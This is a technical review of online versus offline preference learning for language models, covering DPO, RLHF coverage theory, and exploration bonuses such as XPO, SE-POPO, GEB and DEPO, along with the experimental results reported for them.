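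In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fresh judgements matter when the responses are already fresh. They used DPO to train two policies, each on pairs of its own samples. A large language model judged every new pair for one policy, while a reward model trained on AI judgements of older responses judged the pairs for the other. The policy trained with the reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the other. Part of that gap may be because a reward model reproduces AI judgements imperfectly even on responses like those it was trained on.

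Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times the divergence. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the policy's true quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew, on all four data sets.

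### Comparisons of online and offline training

Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether fresh human choices help. They retrained their reward models and policies roughly weekly and used the new policies to collect more comparisons. To rule out the effect of having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One relied on about 44,000 comparisons between responses from early models, and the other on a data set of the same size split evenly among early models, best-of-N sampling and the retrained policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. However, the newer responses were also better, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from the data being on-policy and how much from its quality.

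Guo and colleagues report larger margins, but their offline policy learned from people's choices and their online one from a large AI judge. Human raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained online with DPO 64% of the time and those of the offline one 8% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The offline policy also deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while the online one kept improving. When an AI evaluator compared the summaries, the online policy beat the offline one 82% of the time if it had learned from the large judge, but only 36% of the time if it had learned from a judge as small as the policy itself.

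Tang and colleagues removed this confound by basing both methods on the same fixed set of labelled pairs. Offline training used the pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a preference model, which then labelled pairs of fresh samples from the policy. Both methods used the same loss function, a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four data sets and was generally better at any given KL divergence. Sampling fresh responses therefore helped even though neither method received any preference information beyond the original pairs.

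To find the reason, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on the result. The new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the data sets, even though it saw the same responses and labels as the online policy. Pairs sampled from the strongest trained policies didn't help either. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Breadth and quality were therefore not enough, and it also mattered whether a pair resembled what the policy was producing at that point in training.

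In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chat prompts, where a fixed reward model judged the responses. The chat column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, evaluated by GPT-4o.

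| Source of the responses | Maths (Math500) | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Starting model only | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | unstable |
| Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Refreshed every 5 updates | not tested | 58.5% |
| Refreshed every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |

The refreshed runs differ little from one another, but they beat offline training by about 4 to 5 points in maths and 19 to 23 in chat. The maths checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so on-policy sampling must have a benefit beyond correcting the reward model. A likely one is that the policy learns from mistakes it still makes, whereas old pairs may penalise mistakes it has already stopped making.

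These comparisons are strong evidence for using fresh responses. The evidence for also collecting fresh human choices still comes largely from the 2022 experiment. Asghari and colleagues have since matched the results of 200,000 offline choices with 20,000 online ones, but their rater was simulated and their learner had other improvements as well.

### The coverage each method needs

To compute the coverage coefficient, divide how often a good policy would give each response by how often the model that produced the data gave it, and take the largest ratio. A smaller coefficient is better. For example, if a good policy would give a response 20% of the time and the model gave it 0.1% of the time, the ratio for that response is 200, and a thousand pairs from the model would contain it only about twice.

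Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that offline DPO and RLHF with a reward model need different kinds of coverage, even when both learn from the same fixed choices:

- Offline DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that the coefficient must be bounded for every policy that training might produce.
- RLHF with on-policy samples needs only *local coverage*, which means that the coefficient must be bounded for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

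In each case, the gap between the best policy and the trained one is at most proportional to the coefficient times the reward model's typical error on the data. For DPO, the reward model is the one its policy implies.

A case with three responses shows how DPO can fail without samples from the current policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. The ideal policy stays at 50% each. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C the remaining 10% has exactly the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's differs between A and B. C could be gibberish, and comparisons between A and B would not penalize it. On-policy training would sample C and incur the KL penalty, which is infinite here because the reference policy never gives C. Real language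 models give every response some probability, but even if the reference policy gave C once in a million times, the KL divergence would be about 1.06, which is still a noticeable penalty.

If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, RLHF limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy's objective is at least −R, and the trained policy's is at most R − β × KL. Since the trained policy's objective must be at least as high as the reference policy's, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

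Local coverage is a weaker condition but can still be hard to meet. A policy at a divergence of just 1 from the reference policy can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy gives it only about once in 570,000 times. Global coverage is unattainable for an unrestricted language model. With N possible responses, the reference policy must give at least one of them with probability 1/N or less, so a policy that always gave that response would have a coefficient of at least N.

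Song and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps DPO's fixed choices but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44% to 51% and reduced its divergence from 69 to 49.

### How coverage improves from round to round

Each update in the learning loop changes coverage, which theoretical work usually treats as fixed. Suppose the starting policy gives a better kind of response only 1% of the time. Then about 20 of every 1,000 sampled pairs contain one response of each kind. If users' choices between those responses are enough to raise the better kind's share to 20%, about 320 of the next 1,000 pairs, sampled from the updated policy, will contain both kinds.

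Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* for DPO with policies built from known features and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If each batch is large enough relative to the initial coverage coefficient C, every update produces a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of choices needed to reach an error of ε then grows as C × log(1/ε). Learners that only see pairs from the starting policy need on the order of C/ε² choices in the worst case. At an error of 0.1, the factor multiplying C is 2.3 for on-policy sampling and 100 for sampling from the starting policy.

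The faster rate can hold only while poor coverage is the main obstacle. People's choices are noisy, so even a learner with perfect coverage needs about four times as many choices to halve a small error. The theorem also doesn't cover batches below the threshold, which may contain too few of the better responses to move the policy in the right direction.

### When older data might be enough

In theory, a sufficiently broad offline data set can be enough. Song and colleagues proved that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO. They also constructed a case in which DPO can learn to favour the best response even when the data never include it, because its features lie on a line with those of the responses people compared. This works when the pattern continues beyond the data, unlike the preference for length in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that mixes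 on-policy responses with ones selected in advance for their features, and proved that it needs only two rounds. Careful selection can replace many rounds of updating, at least when the relevant features are known.

Some experiments support this too. Tang and colleagues found that training on the shuffled online data worked nearly as well as online training on one data set, drawn from public chatbot comparisons. When they replaced the loss with simple imitation of the winning responses, the shuffled data matched online training more widely. But developers could obtain such a data set only by running online training first.

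Another objection is that strong models need little steering. If the best policy is close to the reference policy, responses sampled from the reference policy already cover it. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that larger policies gained less from RLHF on reasoning tasks, with both a 32-billion-parameter and a 200-billion-parameter reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. But each reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the result doesn't show how much a large policy would gain from new user choices. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as they enlarged the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Neither study settles whether the objection holds for the largest current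 models.

Hou and colleagues found that training the policy on more prompts brought little benefit when the reward model was fixed, but that more data for the reward model kept helping. Over more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores kept rising while the policy's performance on maths and coding tests soon levelled off. This would be expected if the policy had begun producing responses that the reward model couldn't judge accurately. In a test on maths problems, the reward model's ability to select correct solutions improved almost linearly with the number of different questions in its training data, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones. These labels recorded whether answers were correct, so results may differ for human choices.

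*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar limit on policy training. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. New data can therefore harm the policy if the prompts are poor, even if the responses are recent.

### How old the responses can be

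Developers have a practical reason to tolerate some delay between sampling and updating, because strictly alternating the two leaves hardware idle. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes doing both at once, so each update uses samples from a slightly earlier policy. But small changes in the policy compound over a long response. If training makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 52 times as likely.

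Tang and colleagues shuffled their online data to varying degrees to test how much delay was possible without harming training. Light shuffling made no difference, but beyond a certain point performance fell markedly. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, maths training still worked with 100 updates between refreshes, while chat training became unstable at that interval with the settings used. The safe interval probably depends on how far each update moves the policy, so a number of steps or days that is safe for one system can't be assumed safe for another.

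Human feedback usually involves longer delays than these. In the chat experiments, ten updates covered only about 300 prompts, whereas a weekly collection round can involve thousands of choices. Bai and colleagues showed with weekly rounds that data much older than this can still help, but they didn't compare different intervals.

Training the policy on a user's choice between two old responses can push it to correct a fault it no longer has. For the reward model, the same choice remains valid evidence about those two responses unless people's tastes have changed, but it becomes less relevant as the policy changes.

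### Mixing old and new choices

Discarding old choices creates the opposite error. In the length example, a reward model fitted only to the new comparisons between 250 and 300 words learns that shorter is always better, and the next policy would write answers well below the ideal length. A reward model fitted to both sets of choices places the peak at 200 words if its score can curve with length. If it can only add a fixed amount per word, it would average the two sets and give every length the same score. Mixing old and new choices therefore works only if the reward model is flexible enough to represent both patterns.

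Bai and colleagues added each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models on the whole collection. Their controlled test compared a mix of equal thirds with old data alone, so it doesn't show what share of old data is best.

They also collected choices among responses from several versions of the policy at once, because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the same effect in maths, where the policy's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated during online training. Using several versions restores some variety, but it can't supply a response that none of them is likely to sample.

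## Finding good responses that the policy rarely produces

On-policy sampling can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes gives. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with the best response, A, once in a million times and with B otherwise. A's reward is 1, B's is 0 and β is 0.05. In the formula for the best policy, A's weight is exp(1/0.05) divided by a million, or about 485, and B's is about 1. The best policy therefore gives A about 99.8% of the time. But a learner that starts from the reference policy and samples two responses per round needs about 500,000 rounds on average to sample A once. Until then, people only compare B with itself, and their choices provide no information.

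With β = 1, A hardly matters. Even the best policy produces it less than three times in a million, and a learner that never finds it loses less than two millionths of a point on the penalised objective J. With β = 0.05, that learner loses 0.31 points.

A can also lose its first comparison with B, since people pick A only 73% of the time. Suppose the reward model starts with equal scores and takes a gradient step of size 0.5, as in the earlier example. If A wins, its score moves half a point ahead of B's, and the optimal policy for the new scores produces A about 2% of the time, so A should appear again within about 23 rounds. If A loses, its score falls half a point behind, and the expected wait for its next appearance is 11 billion rounds. A small β lets the loop exploit a good response soon after finding it, but it also means that one unlucky choice can make that response almost disappear.

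*Passive exploration* relies only on the policy's randomness to produce new kinds of responses, while *active exploration* steers sampling towards responses from which the learner can learn more.

### Why the wait can grow exponentially

If a response is one point better than the rest and β is small, missing it costs about 1 − β log(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference policy. A response with probability exp(−1/(2β)) therefore still costs half a point to miss. This table shows how long a passive learner waits for such a response at two samples per round:

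| β | Probability under the reference policy | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 148 | 74 rounds |
| 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 | 11,000 rounds |
| 0.025 | 1 in 485 million | 243 million rounds |

Halving β roughly squares the wait for a good response. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for online DPO when both responses come from the current policy. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case with two responses in which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy learned in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 of a point below the best one. Fresh samples don't help, because they are also copies of the common response. The theorem's constants are conservative, so it covers only six rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01.

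Small values of β are realistic. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. But this range means little without the scale of the rewards, because the wait for a good response depends on the reward gap divided by β.

### What generalization across prompts changes

The lower bound concerns a single prompt, but choices on one prompt can also change a language model's responses to others. Suppose a policy asks a clarifying question in one in a million responses to prompts that look clear, but in 2% of responses to prompts that look vague. If ten of the 64 prompts in a batch look vague and each gets two responses, the policy asks a clarifying question about once every two or three batches. Users' choices on those prompts can then make it ask more often on prompts that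 look clear, which removes the long wait if people like clarifying questions there too.

Partial success can also shorten the search. If a proof has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole proof right about once in a million attempts. But if people prefer attempts with more correct steps, training can improve each step long before a complete proof appears. At 70% per step, about one attempt in 1,250 succeeds, and at 90%, about one in eight does. The exponential wait is therefore a problem mainly when a good kind of response is rare on every prompt and people don't prefer any intermediate response to the usual ones.

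### How XPO rewards untried responses

Most methods of active exploration follow the principle of *optimism*, which means acting on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with the data so far. The learner earns a high reward if that view is correct, and otherwise soon collects the evidence to correct it.

Xie and colleagues apply this principle in Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round has three steps:

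1. The current policy supplies one response to a prompt, and the reference policy supplies another.
2. A person picks one of them.
3. Training looks for the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all choices so far, plus α times the sum of log π(y | x) over every response y that the reference policy has supplied.

The added term lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual responses. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses become more likely. The DPO loss limits how far probabilities can shift only for responses that people have compared, so most of the freed probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

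To see why this counts as optimism, we can rearrange the formula for the best policy:

β log(best(y | x) / ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) equals β log Z(x), the highest value of J that any policy can reach on the prompt. If the reward of a familiar response y is already known, a policy that gives y a lower probability implies a higher V(x), and therefore that better responses exist. Among policies that fit people's choices about equally well, the added term favours the one that implies the highest V(x).

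After the first round of the opening example, people have only compared B with itself, so every policy has the same DPO loss. The added term then pushes B's probability down as far as the training allows, so the next round almost certainly compares A with B. If A keeps winning 73% of the time, the DPO loss keeps A's lead over B close to one point. If A is gibberish, it loses a few comparisons and the DPO loss soon outweighs the added term. Users may see a few bad responses, but this avoids waiting half a million rounds for A to appear.

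The example is easy because A is the only untried response. A real language model can produce far more untried gibberish than untried good answers, and the bonus makes all of it more likely. Optimism saves time only if rejecting one bad response also lowers the scores of many other bad ones.

The guarantee for XPO reflects this. After T rounds, and leaving out logarithmic factors in T, the gap between the best policy and XPO's best policy so far is at most of the order of

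(V_max + R_max) × exp(2R_max) × √(C log|Π| / T)

R_max is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and V_max/β is the largest allowed difference between a response's log-probability under such a policy and under the reference policy. C is the *coverability* of the set of policies, which is the smallest coverage coefficient that any one source of data could achieve for all of them. In the opening example, an even mix of A and B gives a coefficient of at most 2, while the reference policy's coefficient is close to a million. If training could produce a policy that concentrates on any one of N unrelated responses, C would be about N, and the guarantee would allow for trying them all.

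The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set of policies includes the best one, and that training finds the exact minimum in step 3. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a preference model in place of people. Compared with the same procedure without the bonus, XPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3% to 29.4% and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 24.9 to 27.2. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 73.5% to 72.9% with plain DPO but rose to 76.0% with XPO. However, the researchers warn that chat results can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with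 different random seeds, which is more than XPO gained on either chat benchmark.

### When some responses are far better than others

XPO's guarantee avoids exponential growth in 1/β, but its exp(2R_max) factor still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces the problem to comparisons with poor responses. If two responses score 6 and 5 points above a poor one, people choose them over it 99.75% and 99.33% of the time. A learner needs about 2,000 comparisons of each with the poor response to tell them apart reliably. If people compare the two directly, they choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons are enough.

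XPO always takes its second response from the reference policy, so its comparisons become less informative as the learned policy improves. Chen and colleagues propose SE-POPO, which splits training into intervals and takes the second response from a fixed opponent policy within each one. The bonus is the learner's estimate of how often its responses would beat the opponent's. The average of the policies trained in one interval becomes the opponent in the next. Even when the opponent is much worse than the best policy, a learner that beats it nearly as often as possible must improve on it by a meaningful amount. About R_max intervals are therefore enough to bring the opponent close to the best policy.

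Chen and colleagues proved that the number of choices this needs grows as d × R_max⁷/ε², where d is the number of features that determine choices and ε is the allowed gap. At R_max = 5, the R_max⁷ factor is about 78,000, while XPO's exponential factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. The main proof assumes that the probability of each choice is a linear function of known features, and it requires β to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

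The version of SE-POPO run on language models drops part of the bonus, because the full bonus requires new samples from the policy during each update, which was too slow. The remaining part lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's term does. This simplification provably changes the guarantee little when β is small. As a side effect, it can encourage longer responses, because writing them is one way for a policy to lower the probability of the opponent's. Answers from both XPO and SE-POPO were about 4% longer than DPO's.

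A separate test with plain DPO supports the argument about weak opponents. When both responses came from the latest policy, its win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the reference policy, it rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%.

The same problem arises without a language model in *preference-based bandits*, also called dueling bandits. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) measure the difficulty by κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs, where p is the probability that one option beats the other. For scores between −5 and 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Many earlier regret bounds were proportional to κ.

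Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair with the highest value of

estimated score of the first + estimated score of the second + ω

Here ω is the most that any two reward functions that fit the past choices well enough disagree about the difference between the two options' scores. Suppose A, B and C have estimated scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and ω is 0.1 for A and B, 1.1 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. Adding ω to each pair's scores gives totals of 2 for A and B, 2.3 for A and C, and 2.1 for B and C, so GINOP compares A with C even though C has the lowest estimated score. If more choices reduce ω to 0.5 for both pairs that include C, their totals fall to 1.7 and 1.6, and GINOP returns to the options with the highest estimated scores. An option paired with itself has an ω of zero, so the rule favours informative comparisons early on.

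The main term in GINOP's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In place of κ, it has the value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for two equally good options, which is only 4, because a good learner soon compares strong options with each other. κ still appears in a term that matters less as the number of rounds grows. But GINOP can test any option on its list, whereas a language model must generate a response before anyone can judge it. The bound therefore addresses the regret from uninformative comparisons but not the time spent waiting for the model to generate a rare response.

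### Choosing the right opponent

Results so far seem to conflict on which policy the compared responses should come from. Xie and colleagues found that exploration can fail if both responses come from the current policy, while Chen and colleagues found that a fixed reference policy becomes a poor source of responses to compare against. Li and Yan proved that optimistic learners can fail with either choice.

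The first case concerns VPO, a 2024 method that samples both responses from the current policy and measures optimism relative to a fixed *calibration policy*. There are three possible responses. A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy produces each one a third of the time, so the best response isn't rare. The calibration policy produces A more than half the time.

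There is a 4/9 chance that A doesn't appear in the first round. In that case, the data don't rule out that B and C are much better than A, and the bonus makes the policy give them almost all the time. People then compare B and C with each other, which doesn't reveal how either compares with A. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays half a point or more below the best one for ½ exp(R_max/β) rounds, which is 243 million when R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The bonus causes this failure because it directs the policy towards uncertain responses without producing the comparisons with A that would settle the uncertainty.

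In the second case, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as in XPO. The reference policy nearly always gives a poor response, C. A is two points better than B, but both are so much better than C that they beat it almost every time. The learner therefore can't tell that A is better than B, although people would pick A 88% of the time if shown both. Li and Yan proved that this can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with R_max. However, the harm they proved is small, a gap of at least 0.01 points with probability at least 1/64.

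The remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and to measure optimism relative to the latest policy. The comparison policy then improves along with the learner, and the comparisons address the uncertainty that the bonus is based on.

The regret bound for this method grows as

K^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of possible responses, the reward range and log T. K describes how badly the reference policy disagrees with people. If people clearly prefer one response to another, the reference policy must give the preferred one at least 1/K as often as the other. With K at a million and β at 0.05, K^β is only about 2, and regret grows roughly as T^0.51. Li and Yan suspect that growth slightly faster than √T is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential terms.

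The bound is a proof of principle. It covers a single prompt, and it is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which makes it far too large to be useful for text. Li and Yan report no experiments.

### Bonuses that have no effect

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, raise a more basic objection to some optimistic methods. These methods start from a bonus on the reward model equal to the highest value of J that any policy could reach under that model's scores. They proved that, with a KL penalty, this bonus doesn't change the resulting policies.

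The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so adding five points to every response for a prompt raises the highest attainable J by five and changes nothing else. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus without limit and without making any untried response more probable. With some other penalties, such as the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, the bonus does change the policy, but it shifts it towards responses that the reference policy already gives often.

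XPO may still work in practice. Its extra term depends directly on the probabilities of the reference policy's responses, so shifting all the scores can't satisfy it. Li and colleagues show that the version of XPO people run meets their condition for optimism and is a special case of their method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

Li and colleagues require a bonus to push harder for a response the less often past policies have sampled it. Since the combined distribution of all past policies is hard to compute, they use the reference policy in its place. One version of GEB lowers the average probability that the policy gives to the reference policy's responses. This pushes each response down in proportion to how often the reference policy gives it. Other versions use the average of 1/π(y | x) or a related function. In training, they apply the bonus only to responses that people rejected,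 so that it doesn't make preferred responses less likely.

Because GEB uses the reference policy as a stand-in, it still treats a response that was rare at the start as unfamiliar, even if that response has since appeared in hundreds of comparisons.

### Tracking what people have already compared

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the exploration bonus on the comparisons. Its method, DEPO, is related to *count-based exploration*, which gives a larger bonus to things the learner has tried less often.

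DEPO represents each response by the average of the language model's internal activations over its tokens, compressed to 512 numbers. A pair's feature vector, ψ, is the difference between its two responses' representations. The uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons

If every pair belonged to one of a few separate kinds, V would count the comparisons of each kind, and the uncertainty after n of them would be proportional to 1/√(n + λ). With λ = 1, it would halve after three comparisons and fall to a tenth after 99. The matrix extends this to text, where responses seldom repeat exactly but many resemble each other. It estimates only epistemic uncertainty, which more choices would remove, and not the randomness of the choices themselves.

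The theoretical version of DEPO adds this uncertainty to the estimated score difference before calculating the probability that the policy's response would win. This rewards the policy for responses that might be good but that people have rarely compared with the alternatives. The practical version calculates the bonus only for stored pairs, to avoid sampling new responses. The bonus then changes how strongly each old comparison affects the policy, but it can't reward responses that haven't been sampled. The printed formula for this version also raises the probability of the opponent's responses, possibly because of a misprint, while the bonus it approximates lowers it.

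The theoretical gain is doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues give a general regret bound that grows as d√T, where d is the number of features, and one for diverse data that grows as √(dT/γ). Here γ is the least variation that each new comparison adds, on average, in any direction. The second bound, which they present as an improvement, is never smaller than the first, because they assume that feature vectors have a length of at most 1, which means that γ can't exceed 1/d. Both bounds also keep a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, which SE-POPO had removed.

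### How much the bonuses helped

All four methods have results from three rounds of training on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, with a reward or preference model in place of people. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Only results in the same row are comparable, because the training setups differ between rows.

| Experiment | DPO | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
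| Xie and colleagues | 27.3% | 29.4% | |
| Chen and colleagues | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% (SE-POPO) |
| Li and colleagues | 25.7% | not tested | 24.9% to 28.3% (three versions of GEB) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% (DEPO) |

Most of the bonuses helped, but one version of GEB did worse than DPO. Many of the differences are also no larger than the variation that Xie and colleagues saw between random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report DPO and XPO results within 0.05 points of those from Chen and colleagues. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the two rows probably shouldn't count as independent evidence for XPO.

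Chen and colleagues argue that a fairer test uses the same judge in training and evaluation, since the same people would normally provide both kinds of judgement. By that measure, the gains on held-out prompts were smaller. DPO won 72.4% of comparisons against the starting model, XPO 73.0% and SE-POPO 73.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DEPO won 74.1% and DPO 72.5%, but DEPO's advantage disappeared when they doubled the weight of the bonus or cut it to a tenth.

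Ordinary chat prompts may be a poor test of exploration, since a capable model already gives good answers to most of them. Li and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment on maths. They started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 on which correct answers were less common. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

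| Test | DPO | GEB |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

These are the largest gains from GEB, and they appear where the theory predicts them. But a policy that fails a problem twice may still solve it far more often than once in a million attempts. Every training pair also needed a correct answer, so the experiment could only use problems for which one was available. The experiment shows that a bonus can help with uncommon responses, but leaves open whether it can find extremely rare ones.

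Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO on programming problems, where the response that passed more tests won. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones. The best results among DPO, XPO and a version of SE-POPO at each difficulty were 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. DEPO's advantage was smallest on the hard problems, where good responses are rarest.

### When a learner can do without a bonus

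*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that, with a KL penalty, a learner can achieve low regret without exploration bonuses by sampling from the policy that is best under its current reward estimates.

The KL penalty makes this possible by keeping the policy random. If all estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. At β = 1, this fraction is 37%, so a response that was common at the start stays fairly common however wrong the estimates are. At β = 0.05, it is about one part in 485 million, which offers almost no protection.

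This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound of Xie and colleagues. In their two-response case, the good response is rare under both the reference policy and the early trained policies, so a greedy learner can miss it for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β. A regret bound that covers such cases can grow slowly with T only if it includes a constant factor that is exponentially large in 1/β. This factor is harmless when β is large, but when β is small it can exceed the number of choices any developer could collect.

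Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, help show what optimism adds. They proved that, with a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the reward estimates behind it. Squared errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the gaps can add up to regret that grows only with log T, rather than with √T as is usual without the penalty.

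In general, the bound averages over responses from a policy somewhere between the learner's and the best one, and the learner may have no data from such a policy. But if the estimates are never too low, the bound holds for an average over the learner's own responses, which people compare. An optimistic bonus is one way to keep the estimates from being too low.

For their optimistic algorithm, Wu and colleagues proved a regret bound proportional to (1/β) × log T × the *eluder dimension*. The last factor measures, roughly, how many times a learner's estimates can fit all the earlier comparisons and still be wrong about a new one. The bound grows only linearly with 1/β, but it can still be large if the learner has to search through many responses. If rewards depend on a few known features, the eluder dimension is small. If a million responses have unrelated rewards, it can be about a million,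 because the learner has to try each of them.

They also propose an algorithm that needs less computation and has no explicit bonus. With a KL penalty, it samples either from the current policy or from two versions of it, one tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other towards low ones. Its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the proof applies only as T becomes very large, after the learner has had time to find even the rare responses, and it doesn't bound how long that takes.

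In simulations with ten possible responses and two other penalties related to KL, greedy sampling was competitive with both algorithms. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness the penalty preserves. With only ten responses, good ones are easy to find, so the simulations don't test the conditions under which passive exploration fails.

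## Choosing which sampled responses to show

The optimism bonuses described above change what the policy samples. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample many candidates per prompt, and choose which two to show. The extra candidates take more computing time but no more reading time. For the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example, sampling 100 candidates per prompt instead of two cuts the average wait for it to appear from 500,000 prompts to 10,000, but a selection rule must then pick it out of the 100.

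### The uncertainty that choices can remove

Suppose four reward models, fitted to the same choices from different random starting points, each predict the chance that people will pick response A over response B. For one pair of responses, all four predict 0.5. For another, they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

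A pick from the even pair is equally likely under all four models, so it gives no reason to trust one over another. If someone picks A from the disputed pair, that pick was nine times as likely under the two models that predicted 0.9 as under the other two. If we weight the models by how well they predicted the pick, those two get 90% of the weight, and the predicted chance that the next person picks A from that pair rises from 0.5 to 0.82. On average, a pick from the disputed pair gives 0.53 bits of information about which models are right.

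The models' disagreement reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which more choices would remove. The rest of the uncertainty in a choice is randomness in the choice itself. The variance of a single choice is 0.25 for both pairs. For the disputed pair, 0.16 of this is epistemic and 0.09 is randomness, while for the even pair all of it is randomness.

### Estimating it with an ensemble

The usual way to measure this disagreement is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put ten small networks on top of one frozen language model, Gemini Nano. Training pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, so the ten still disagree wherever the choices provide little evidence. This ensemble predicted single choices about as well as one ordinary reward model, but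 was much better at predicting several choices jointly. Joint predictions reflect epistemic uncertainty. In the example, two people should agree 82% of the time on the disputed pair but only 50% on the even pair. Switching off random parts of a single network several times and comparing the results takes less compute. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) applies this method to DPO.

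Small ensembles give rough estimates of variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical error of the estimate as √(2/(K − 1)) of the true variance for K members, if the scores follow a normal distribution. That is 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. Selecting the pair with the largest estimated variance makes the error worse. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and the ensemble has probably overestimated the variance of the one selected.

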